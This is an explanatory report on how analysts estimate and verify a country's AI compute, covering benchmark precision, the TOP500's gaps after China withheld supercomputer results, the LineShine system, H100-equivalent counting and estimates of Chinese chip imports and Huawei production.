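# Verifying a country's AI compute when it stops publishing supercomputer results

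## What is being measured, and what counts as verifying it

AI compute is the processing power used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Governments want to know how much of it other countries have because developers with more compute can train larger models and serve more users. The United States, which has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China since October 2022, also needs to know whether the restrictions work. For three decades the nearest thing to a public register of national computing power was the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers published every June and November. The list is now a poor guide because entry is voluntary. China kept its fastest machines off it for years before entering one in June 2026. According to Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), most of the large cloud companies do not compete for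 a place. Analysts therefore have to estimate a country's AI compute from other evidence, and anyone who wants to hold a state to a promise about its compute also has to check what the state declares.

### Chips, clusters and precision

An AI chip is a processor specialized for the arithmetic inside AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known; others include Google's TPUs and the Chinese company Huawei's Ascend series. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) classifies unfamiliar chips by whether they have circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, fast memory and support for low-precision numbers, and whether anyone has trained a notable model on them. A cluster is a group of AI chips connected by a fast network so that they can work together on one job. A data center is the building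 or campus around them, with its power supply and cooling. The largest cluster identified in the paper as of March 2025 was Colossus, owned by the American company xAI, which had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households.

Computing speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the number of additions or multiplications a machine completes each second. An exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ of them. The figure means little without the precision, which is the number of bits used for each number. Scientists who simulate the climate or the behavior of materials mostly want 64 bits (FP64), about sixteen significant decimal digits, because rounding errors can build up over a long calculation. Neural networks work with much less precise arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, believes that most of the largest training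 runs now use 8-bit numbers (FP8). Numbers with fewer bits take less circuitry to multiply and less time to move, so the same chip can do many more operations per second.

How many more depends on the design. The table compares one H100, the Nvidia chip analysts use as their reference, with the entire LineShine system, the Chinese supercomputer that leads the TOP500.

| Precision | One H100 (operations per second) | All of LineShine (operations per second) |
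|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 67 × 10¹² | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| FP16 | 990 × 10¹² | 11 × 10¹⁸ |
| 8-bit | 1,979 × 10¹² | 40.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The LineShine column comes from Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026). The H100 column comes from NVIDIA, with the two lower rows halved. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that NVIDIA normally quotes speeds "with sparsity", a mode that skips zeros in the data, and that these speeds are double what most users can get. Going from 64-bit to 16-bit arithmetic makes an H100 about fifteen times faster but LineShine only four times faster.

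All of these are theoretical peaks. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a peak as a limit that no program will exceed, calculated on paper from the number of operations per clock cycle. Operators have to run a program on a machine to find out what it achieves in practice.

### How Linpack works

The TOP500 uses the Linpack benchmark (HPL), which times a machine solving a dense system of linear equations, Ax = b. Here A is an n-by-n table of random numbers, b is a list of n known numbers, and x holds the n unknowns. The program uses an organized version of the elimination taught in school. It first splits A into two triangular matrices, L and U (the LU factorization), swapping rows as it goes to avoid dividing by very small numbers. It then solves for the unknowns one at a time, which takes hardly any time by comparison. The factorization needs about ⅔n³ operations, so doubling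 n makes the work eight times as large. The score is the operation count divided by the running time.

Operators choose the matrix size n, and they score highest when the matrix nearly fills the machine's memory. LineShine's run had n = 37,647,359. At eight bytes per number, the matrix took up about 11 of the machine's roughly 13 petabytes of memory, and solving it took about 3.6 × 10²² operations. At LineShine's score of 2.198 exaflop/s, that takes about four and a half hours.

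The rules in TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* require 64-bit floating-point arithmetic throughout. They exclude programs that find a rough answer in lower precision and then refine it, and programs that emulate 64-bit arithmetic with integers. The low-precision circuits that make a chip good at AI therefore add nothing to its Linpack score. A designer who replaces some 64-bit circuits with low-precision ones lowers the score while making the chip better for AI. Nvidia has made a similar trade. Its Blackwell generation is slower at 64-bit arithmetic than the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025, *HPL-MxP Benchmark*).

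HPL-MxP, the benchmark that Dongarra and Luszczek describe, lets a machine factor the matrix in low precision, which Linpack forbids. The machine uses those factors to get a rough solution, then to correct it round by round in 64-bit arithmetic until it passes the same accuracy test as a Linpack run. A run that needs more than 50 rounds is invalid. The scoring formula is the same as Linpack's, so the machine gets credit for the standard number of operations whatever precision it used.

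The work of factorization grows with n³, while each round of correction grows only with n², so a large run spends nearly all its time in low precision. The technical note *HPL-MxP* treats this as a defect, since the result measures little besides the speed of the chips' matrix units. Entries that used FP8 began to appear around a supercomputing conference in late 2025. Halving the precision roughly doubles the score for the same problem, and the rules now require at least 16 bits. For estimating AI compute, the emphasis on matrix units is closer to an advantage, although solving equations is still a different task from training a model.

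LineShine and El Capitan, a machine at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, rank in opposite order on the two tests. On Linpack, TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives LineShine 2.198 exaflop/s and El Capitan 1.809. On the mixed-precision test, El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflop/s and LineShine came fourth with 7.92, probably because it runs entirely on general-purpose processors (CPUs), without separate low-precision accelerators. The top ten was unchanged in TOP500's November list (2026), so anyone using the ranking to judge AI capacity would still put China's machine first. Both machines are far less powerful than the largest AI clusters. Colossus had a 16-bit peak of 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in early 2025, about eighteen times LineShine's.

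### Counting in H100-equivalents

Since most AI clusters have no benchmark score, analysts count chips instead, and to add up chips of different kinds they need a common unit. The one that Epoch AI uses is the H100-equivalent, or H100e:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the H100's peak from the table above, so one H100 counts as 1. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that China has acquired roughly 650,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and converts them to about 499,000 H100e. Each chip therefore counts as 0.77, which implies a peak of about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. ChinaTalk says that uncertain conversion factors for Chinese chips, especially Huawei's, are among the main reasons for the wide range around its total for domestic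 production.

By the same formula, LineShine's 8-bit peak is about 20,000 H100e, a tenth of Colossus, compared with an eighteenth at 16 bits. The gap shrinks because LineShine is four times faster at 8 bits than at 16, while an H100 is only twice as fast, and because the formula counts 8-bit integer operations the same as the 8-bit floating-point operations that developers prefer for training. Dongarra's report lists only an 8-bit integer figure for LineShine. Since the choice of number format can change a comparison by nearly a factor of two, H100e is adequate for order-of-magnitude comparisons but should not be relied on much for finer ones.

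A chip's usefulness also depends on more than peak arithmetic, so H100e can be a misleading unit. One example is the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay within the export rules. By ChinaTalk's figures, an H20 comes to about 0.15 H100e, and it takes five to match one Ascend 910C. But Nvidia gave the H20 unusually high memory bandwidth, so it can move data between memory and processor very fast. This matters when a finished model answers users' questions (inference), because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly and often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. ChinaTalk judges that an H20 is arguably better than an H100 for that work. A country with many H20s can therefore serve far more users than its H100e total suggests, although the total is a more accurate guide to its capacity for training a large new model.

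Networking causes an error in the other direction. The H800, an earlier Nvidia chip for China, had roughly the H100's arithmetic speed but slower links to other chips, and ChinaTalk counts it as a full H100e. Training spreads one job over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so slower links reduce performance in a way that the H100e count doesn't reflect. The effects of software and reliability are even harder to quantify. ChinaTalk calls it an open question how well Huawei's chips and software perform in practice. It also notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and that its total includes chips that have since burned out. H100e totals therefore measure rated capacity, which can differ a good deal from the work the chips do.

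### Owned, usable, located, used

"How much compute does China have?" can mean several things, and the answers differ by large amounts.

A country's AI compute can mean the chips its government and companies own, or the compute its developers can rent, including chips abroad that they use through a cloud service. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100e in total. Remote access accounts for more than a third of that total and is the part ChinaTalk is least sure about. A country's AI compute stock includes only the chips it holds, not those it rents abroad. ChinaTalk's counts for chips inside China add up to about 1.8 million H100e.

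The compute located in a country also differs from the compute its users can access. The biggest unknown in ChinaTalk's figure for remote access is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ChinaTalk links to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and Oracle, an American cloud provider. A survey of data centers on Chinese soil would miss this cluster, and a survey of Malaysia would find it but could easily credit it to Malaysia. Pilz and colleagues warn that their own country shares have the same limitation, since outsiders can use many of the systems in their data remotely. National totals for location add up to the world's supply, but totals for access can exceed it, because Chinese and American customers may both be able to rent the same chips, and an analyst who adds up the national figures will count those chips twice.

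Outsiders have the most difficulty establishing what the chips are used for. The same cluster can train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next. Epoch AI, which studies data centers mainly from satellite images and permits, says that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it and how much of it they use, since AI companies often keep their rental deals secret.

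The policy determines which of these questions matters. Export controls on chips govern where hardware goes, so a Chinese company that rents the same hardware in Malaysia may break no rule. An agreement to limit large training runs would govern how chips are used, and a complete count of chips would only set an upper bound on how much training a state could be doing.

### Estimates, monitoring and verification

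An estimate is a figure that someone works out from the available evidence. It doesn't require the country to cooperate or to have promised anything. A good estimate includes a range. ChinaTalk's median of 2.8 million H100e, for example, has a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million, meaning that its author thinks there is a 90% chance that the true figure is in that range.

Monitoring means collecting information about a place or an activity over time, such as by taking a satellite image of a building site every month or continuously recording its power use. The results can inform an estimate or help show whether a state is keeping its commitments.

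In verification, a state makes a declaration, a formal statement of what it holds, normally because an agreement obliges it to. Others test the declaration against evidence they have reason to trust and judge whether the state has complied. People also use the word more loosely. Under the heading "Verification", Epoch AI describes comparing six sources on the power capacity of OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Such cross-checking makes an estimate more reliable, but it involves no declaration and no finding of compliance.

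Verifying a declaration means checking both its correctness (whether what the state declared is true) and its completeness (whether it declared everything). Suppose a country declares ten data centers holding a total of 500,000 H100e. Inspectors with full access could verify correctness to within a small margin by visiting all ten and counting the chips. Even if every chip were where it should be, they would still know almost nothing about whether the country had an eleventh site. To establish completeness, they would need evidence about the rest of the country, which more visits to the declared sites would not provide.

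Like a system of declarations, the TOP500 gives better evidence about the machines it includes than about those it omits. A Linpack run includes a check on the accuracy of the answer, which gives some reason to believe an individual score. But no operator has ever had to enter every machine it owns, so a country's absence from the list is no evidence that it lacks the machines.

Comparing a list with a total from an independent source can show roughly how complete the list is. Epoch AI does this for its own database of data centers. It compares the compute at the sites it has found with the total from its records of chip sales, and estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI can calculate even this wide interval only because the chip trade provides a second set of numbers. Where smugglers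 supplied some of a country's chips, those numbers are also partly guesswork.

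## What the TOP500 showed, and what was lost when China held back

The TOP500 began as an exercise for a small conference in Germany in June 1993. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), the list's compilers repeated the exercise that November out of curiosity and then decided to continue. The list was especially informative about China because Chinese institutions were keen to take part. Jack Dongarra, the University of Tennessee computer scientist who introduced the Linpack benchmark and co-founded the list, recalls in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country* that countries used to treat a place in the top ten as a trophy. Chinese machines held first place from 2013 through 2017.

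### How a machine gets on the list

A supercomputer appears on the TOP500 list only if someone submits it. The submission form asks for the manufacturer and model, the site and country, the year of installation, the type of customer and main application, the number of processors, the memory, and a Linpack score. The submitter promises that the details are correct to the best of their knowledge. The organizers compare them with other sources and draw a random sample of the 500 systems. For each system in the sample, they ask the submitter to put them in touch with the site that runs it. An entry outside the sample can be accepted without anyone contacting the site.

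Other rules deal with exaggeration. The organizers can reject a machine designed mainly to score well on Linpack or assembled just for the test. They also limit the performance a manufacturer can list at its own premises to 5% of the total it has installed.

Outsiders could learn more from an entry than the machine's rank. The gap between its Linpack score and its theoretical peak shows how well the chips, memory and network work together. Many operators also submit results for HPCG, a test that depends more on moving data and so comes closer to ordinary scientific work. The Chinese machine Sunway TaihuLight led the list in 2016 and 2017. According to Dongarra's report on LineShine, it reached 74% of its peak on Linpack but only 0.3% on HPCG, where Japan's Fugaku later reached 2.8%. An analyst could infer that China's designers had fast processors but a weak memory system, which the rank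 alone did not show.

### What China stopped submitting, and when

The United States restricted Chinese access to Intel processors in 2015, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*. Despite this, China kept submitting results to the TOP500, and its TaihuLight system took first place in 2016. By 2017, China had 202 systems on the list and the United States had 143.

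The later sanctions targeted the supercomputing organizations themselves. Asia Financial reported that the US government blacklisted five of them in 2019 for using their machines for military and nuclear purposes, which barred American companies from selling them chips or other parts. The Next Platform's *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* describes further sanctions in April 2021 on the chip designers Phytium and Sunway and the centers that host their largest machines. By 2022, at least 12 Chinese supercomputing entities were on the blacklist, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. A Chinese scientist involved in the work told the newspaper that year that the supply of data to the TOP500 had "halted indefinitely".

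Sources differ by up to six years on when China stopped submitting systems. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) gives 2017. Cozma's *TOP500 at ISC'26* (2026) implies the same year by calling LineShine the first Chinese submission in nine years. Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs* (2026) gives 2019, Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* gives about 2021, and Reuters gives 2023.

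China as a whole can't have stopped submitting in 2017, the earliest date. The list added 133 new systems in June 2018 and 153 that November, according to Eastmoney's *TOP500新增28套超算*, a Chinese-language analysis of the November 2026 list. At that rate, a country that stopped submitting in 2017 would have lost most of its entries within a couple of years. China still had 173 in November 2021. It had the same number in mid-2022, when the United States had 126, according to South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*. The machines that dropped off the list in November 2026 also suggest a later date. Half of them were Chinese, and all the machines that dropped off had spent an average of 5.4 years on the list, so a typical one had entered in 2021.

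Before LineShine, a Chinese machine last led the list in 2017. The national flagships were missing from it by 2021 at the latest, while commercial operators kept submitting systems until about then and mostly stopped afterwards. By November 2026 China had fallen to 18 systems, compared with 163 for the United States, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Secrecy may not explain all of the decline, since Tom's Hardware points out that Chinese buyers also had more trouble getting the latest hardware.

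### OceanLight and Tianhe-3

The most important omissions are two machines that experts believe can exceed one exaflop/s: OceanLight, the successor to TaihuLight, and Tianhe-3, from China's National University of Defense Technology. The Next Platform, a trade publication, cited an unnamed source who said both had completed Linpack runs in March 2021, a month before the second round of blacklisting. No machine passed one exaflop/s on the TOP500 until the American system Frontier in 2022.

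Dongarra, however, told the South China Morning Post in 2022 that the TOP500 had received no runs from either machine. A year later, in Ling's *US guru says China’s supercomputer power may exceed all countries*, he said that the Chinese exascale machines, possibly three by then, had not run the benchmarks at all. The operators could have run Linpack without telling him, so The Next Platform's source may still be right, but neither machine has a published score.

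Most of what outsiders know about the two machines comes from papers by scientists who used them, including entries for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for scientific computing. These papers often describe the hardware, but the descriptions are easy to misread. Asia Financial mentions one that credited a Sunway supercomputer with 39 million cores, four times as many as Frontier. Cores vary so much that the core count is a poor guide to speed. TaihuLight, for example, has more cores than Frontier but is about fifteen times slower on Linpack. At TaihuLight's peak speed per core, 39 million cores would reach about 0.46 exaflop/s, so the newer machine can reach an exaflop/s only if each of its cores is at least twice as fast.

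The speed of a scientific program is an even poorer guide. One team used about four-fifths of LineShine to simulate a network of 86 billion neurons, and Dongarra gives the program's speed as 24.4 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is a thousandth of an exaflop/s). LineShine's Linpack score is ninety times higher. If the machine had stayed off the list, an analyst relying on that speed would have had a correct but nearly useless lower limit on its performance.

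Dongarra told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese colleagues had said they were not permitted to submit the results. He thinks Beijing feared provoking tougher American restrictions. His evidence is second-hand and he is partly guessing, but the timing fits, since the United States had blacklisted the organizations that would have submitted the machines. Zhou Yu, a geographer at Vassar College, noted in 2022, however, that some Chinese universities were still sending data to international rankings, so it was unclear whether anyone had issued a general order. China's domestic ranking has the same gap: insideHPC found no exascale machine on a Chinese computing society's list of the country's 100 fastest supercomputers.

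### LineShine and the partial return

LineShine entered the TOP500 in first place in June 2026. Its promoters had advertised a target of 2 exaflop/s, which Jon Peddie Research treated as unverified until the TOP500 published a slightly higher score.

Dongarra's technical report, dated the same day as the list, describes a machine whose development began in 2023. It has about 90 cabinets of LX2 processors and draws 42 megawatts. The report does not identify the processor's manufacturer or fabrication process, the two details an export-control analyst would most like to know. According to Tom's Hardware, Jon Peddie Research has attributed the chip to Huawei. Tom's Hardware considers the 7-nanometer-class process of SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, the obvious candidate for how the chip was made, but only by elimination.

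The report has some inconsistencies, including two different figures for the fast memory on each processor, but its main numbers are consistent. Each node (a server within the machine) has two 304-core LX2 processors. Dividing the official core count of 13,789,440 by 608 gives exactly 22,680 nodes, the number in the report's comparison with other machines. At 120.6 teraflop/s per node, their combined peak is 2.735 exaflop/s, in line with the official entry. The 45,360 processors would draw 31 megawatts at their rated 690 watts each, which leaves a plausible 11 megawatts for memory, networking and everything else. Tom's Hardware reports only 20,480 nodes, but that is probably the size of the largest scientific runs Dongarra describes.

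Anyone can do these checks from a desk, and they would catch a careless exaggeration but not a careful one. Scientists also seem to be using the machine for real work, since they based 14 Gordon Bell submissions on it, six of which became finalists. The node count also gives a clue to Chinese chip production. Each LX2 contains two compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, so LineShine alone required 90,720 working dies from a manufacturer that nobody has officially named.

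Outside experts can only guess why China submitted LineShine after holding back the others. Addison Snell, who heads the supercomputing research firm Intersect360, told Reuters he was surprised by the wish for recognition, but not by the speed. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California sees the submission as an attempt to persuade the world that export controls are useless, which he thinks will work only if people ignore the details. Tom's Hardware suggests that disclosure had become safer. LineShine has no Western parts for Washington to cut off, and its developers reportedly used no public funding.

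Safety alone probably doesn't explain why China disclosed LineShine. According to The Next Platform, OceanLight and Tianhe-3 also use Chinese designs throughout, and they are still missing from the list. LineShine could take first place, whereas a machine that only just exceeds one exaflop/s would have come fourth or fifth in 2026. This supports Snell and Goodrich's explanation. So does the publicity, since Shenzhen Government Online (2026) announced the ranking with a photograph of Lu Yutong, the chief designer, receiving the award in Hamburg. China also gave up fairly little secrecy by disclosing LineShine, because a machine made entirely of CPUs reveals little about the chips that Chinese companies use for AI.

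The November list included no other big Chinese system, according to TOP500 (2026), and the only new Chinese entry came from the cloud business of China Telecom, a state-owned telephone company. It combines processors from the Chinese company Hygon with C588 accelerators from MetaX, a Chinese GPU designer. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) calls it one of the most interesting newcomers and notes that no new system with Hygon chips had joined the list since 2018. It may be more informative about AI than LineShine because it provides a measured result for Chinese GPUs in a commercial cloud. However, the result is for 64-bit arithmetic, and one entry doesn't show how many such clusters China Telecom owns.

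### How the gaps distort the rest of the list

Frontier is recorded as the first exascale computer, but if The Next Platform's source was right, it was the third.

Older entries then drop off, because the list has only 500 places and the score needed for the last one rises. It was 1.65 petaflop/s in November 2021 and 2.86 in November 2026. A Chinese machine with a score of 2.7 would have made the list in June 2026 and missed it in November, even if its performance hadn't changed. A country that keeps submitting results replaces such machines with new ones. In November 2026, by Eastmoney's count, China lost fourteen systems and gained one, which took its total from about 31 to 18.

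After a few years of China holding back results, trends in the TOP500 reflect who submits machines more than who builds them. China's count has fallen by 90% since 2021, while the country acquired much of the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates it now holds. The missing submissions also distort figures that seem unrelated to China, such as Intel's share of the list, which fell from 82% of systems in 2021 to 50% now. China's withdrawal probably accounts for part of that fall, because most of the machines that left the list in November had only CPUs, mainly Intel models from 2017 to 2019, and half of the departing machines were Chinese.

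When a country resumes submitting only selected machines, the list's totals can give a false picture of growth. The combined performance of all 500 machines rose by 25% in the six months to June 2026, from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflop/s. Without LineShine it would have risen by about 10%. More than half of the apparent growth came from the decision to submit that one machine, but a reader who saw only the totals would have attributed it to a surge in construction. A government that controls what its institutions submit can choose when its computing power appears to jump and which kind of computing the world sees.

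### How much was lost for AI

When China held back, the TOP500 lost less information about the country's AI compute than one might expect. LineShine counts as about 20,000 H100e. If OceanLight, Tianhe-3 and a third exascale machine each matched it, the four together would come to about 80,000 H100e, under 5% of ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China. More entries from ordinary Chinese operators would probably not have added much either, if they had resembled the CPU clusters that are now dropping off the list.

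American AI clusters are nearly as hard to find on the list. Microsoft's Eagle, at No. 7, is the only machine in the top ten from a cloud company. Its theoretical peak implies that it has roughly 13,000 H100s, about a fifteenth as many chips as Colossus. Its entry gives no power figure. Goodrich told Reuters that LineShine would not make the top five if the big cloud companies submitted their systems.

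Owners of private clusters have little reason to run Linpack, which *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes as a distraction for them. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware in Colossus cost $7 billion. If it lasts four years, that is about $200,000 an hour. A run as long as LineShine's four and a half hours would use roughly $900,000 of machine time, plus whatever the trial runs took, and the result would be a poor measure of how well the cluster trains models.

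Companies account for a growing share of AI computing, but fewer of their systems appear on the TOP500. In Pilz and colleagues' data, companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The number of industrial systems on the TOP500 fell from 258 in November 2021 to 146 in November 2026. The November 2026 list had just 27 new systems, the fewest ever, and only two of them were industrial. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the shortage to AI data centers, which are absorbing new hardware. A year earlier, The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) had described the list as the machines that "happened to submit" results.

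The greater loss is evidence about quality. Analysts can count Huawei's Ascend chips without the TOP500, but a mixed-precision score from a large Ascend cluster would help show how well thousands of them work together, which ChinaTalk leaves open. Regular submissions from the national centers would also have let analysts follow the progress of Chinese processors and networks year by year. Instead, they have to compare TaihuLight with LineShine and guess what happened in the decade between.

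### An independent list of AI clusters

Pilz and colleagues compiled their own list to make up for the lack of submissions, and Epoch AI later published it as a database of GPU clusters. They searched the web for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", used the language model GPT-4o to extract system names from the articles, and added machines from existing lists, including TOP500 entries with many GPUs. They looked up each system's chips, owner, location and starting date by hand. They included a system if, when it started up, it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. They found 501 such systems for the period from 2019 to early 2025.

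Even so, the database covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025, and its coverage was uneven. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) puts coverage at 43% for Meta, 20% for Microsoft, 10% for Amazon's cloud business and nothing for Apple. The database included less than 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. Using a national total from the market research firm IDC, Epoch AI estimates that the database captured 10–20% of China's 16-bit performance.

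The gaps in the database matter for its most striking result, that the United States had about 75% of the performance and China 15%. Pilz and colleagues believe this distribution is broadly representative. But the five-to-one ratio is only right if they found about the same fraction of each country's machines. If they found 20% of America's and 10% of China's, the true ratio would be two and a half to one. If those percentages were reversed, it would be ten to one. The United States is ahead in both cases, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

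Epoch AI also had to worry that publishing its data would make it harder to collect more, because it had seen reports that Chinese organizations were becoming less open in response to American think tanks writing about them. To protect its sources, it removed names and links from the Chinese entries and rounded their numbers to one significant figure. A Chinese cluster listed with 10,000 chips could have anywhere from 9,500 to almost 15,000, and outsiders without special access cannot check. Epoch AI has since marked *GPU Clusters* as deprecated and refers readers to its newer database of data centers.

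## Counting the chips a country could have obtained legally

Instead of searching for clusters one by one, an analyst who wants a national total can start from the factories. Only a few companies design and make advanced AI chips, so it is possible to estimate how many a country has bought or produced without knowing where any of them are:

AI compute stock = legal imports + domestic production + smuggled chips

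Chips that a country's companies rent abroad go on a separate line.

ChinaTalk published a count of this kind for China in April 2026.

| Line | Median (H100e) | 90% interval | High end ÷ low end | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 | Nvidia's and AMD's accounts, export rules |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 2.0 | Company reports, analysts' shipment figures |
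| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 7.0 | Press and court reports, a simulation |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 3.0 | Known clusters abroad, tender documents, a simulation |

The four lines add up to 2.8 million H100e. The 90% interval for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, runs almost exactly from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. If the errors are independent, that range is too wide, because all four lines are very unlikely to be near their lowest or highest values at once. The range would then be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. However, the errors may well be related. A company that can rent chips in Malaysia has less reason to smuggle them, so one line might be low when the other is high, but a mistake about how many Nvidia chips reached Southeast Asia could push both lines in the same direction.

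### Foreign chips

Legal imports are the best-documented part of a country's chip count because the sellers are public companies. Nvidia and AMD report revenue every quarter, and Epoch AI starts from those reports and executives' comments to estimate how many chips of each kind the companies sold. ChinaTalk's import figures come from Epoch AI's data.

The export rules have also made the counting easier. Each time Washington tightened them, Nvidia designed a weaker chip just for China.

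| Chip | When China could buy it | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| AMD MI250X | Until October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | After October 2023, until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | After October 2023 | 32,500 | 22,000 |

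Nvidia's total H20 sales roughly equal the number China bought. But Nvidia sold the A100 all over the world, and its accounts don't show precisely how many went to China. ChinaTalk attributes most of the uncertainty in this line to the A100, although that chip supplied only about 13% of the compute.

A second check compares the sales figures with the supply of parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the special memory the chips need. In its *AI chip components documentation*, Epoch AI describes how it calculates the memory, packaging and silicon needed for the chips in its sales estimates, then compares those amounts with industry estimates of what the suppliers could deliver. If the chips needed more memory than the world's supply, the sales estimate would have to be wrong. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page also lists a database,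 launched in October 2026, that uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate how many AI chips each country has.

Epoch AI estimates how many of the chips sold went to each buyer, using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own studies of data centers. It estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that five American companies owned more than 70%. Google had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. The Chinese share counts only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and excludes smuggled and rented chips.

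ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Huawei chips add up to about 1.16 million H100e, or 6% of a world total of 20 million. This is consistent with Epoch AI's 5% but doesn't independently confirm it, since ChinaTalk took both figures from Epoch AI. Including smuggled chips, other Chinese brands and remote access raises China's share to 14%.

### Chips made in China

Huawei accounts for 78% of the compute in ChinaTalk's domestic line, and nine smaller designers make up the rest. The largest of these, Alibaba's T-Head, has sold about 470,000 chips, but they are so much weaker than an H100 that they add only 70,500 H100e. ChinaTalk could use company reports for the smaller designers, and it expects better figures as more of them go public and have to publish prospectuses. Some of its numbers stop in mid-2025. It leaves out at least two companies that have each shipped 10,000 chips or more,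 because it could not find the chips' specifications.

Huawei is not listed on a stock exchange, and estimates of its output vary widely. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, collects several for 2025. The US Department of Commerce expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought Huawei would finish 200,000 to 300,000, and people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire also tried 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive assumption, and Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei did make that many. If so, the US government's public figure was too low by a factor of four.

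Without reliable sales figures, analysts work from the parts. An AI chip needs one or more compute dies and usually several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to keep them supplied with data. A packaging plant then joins them into one unit. The scarcest of these sets the limit:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smallest of (good dies ÷ dies per chip), (memory ÷ memory per chip) and packaging capacity

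Packaging yield is the share of assembled units that work. Dies have their own yield, which depends strongly on their size. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies without a defect is about e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per unit area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a process that gets 70% good dies at 137 square millimeters, the size of one of Huawei's phone chips. At the same defect density, only 12% of dies would be good at 800 square millimeters.

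This probably explains why Huawei moved to smaller dies. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, while the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, the yield would rise from 18% to 35%. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would produce about three times as many good ones. The actual defect density at SMIC, Huawei's main Chinese manufacturer, could be quite different.

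In 2025, however, SemiAnalysis thought memory limited Huawei more than dies did. It estimated that Huawei could get as many as 1.5 million dies, enough for 750,000 two-die chips, but only enough memory to finish at most 300,000 chips. Huawei also had dies from abroad. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million for it in 2023 and 2024, so an analyst can't work out SMIC's capacity just by counting Huawei's chips.

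### Why the estimate depends on memory

China bought large amounts of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American export controls on it took effect around the start of 2025. Epoch AI's calculation of how much of this stock was left at the start of 2026 shows how a production estimate works and how easily it can go wrong.

It starts with a stockpile of 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each and assumes that 80% went to Huawei, which gives 166 million gigabytes. It estimates that Huawei had made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 Ascend 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each since late 2024. Those chips contain 97 million gigabytes, so at a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei would have used 122 million to make them. The remaining 45 million gigabytes, again at a yield of 80%, would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

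The answer is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either number changes it a lot. Elsewhere in the same analysis, Epoch AI describes the stockpile only as more than 10 million stacks. If it were exactly 10 million and nothing else changed, there would be enough for only 40,000 more chips. With the original stockpile and a packaging yield of 90%, there would be enough for about 410,000.

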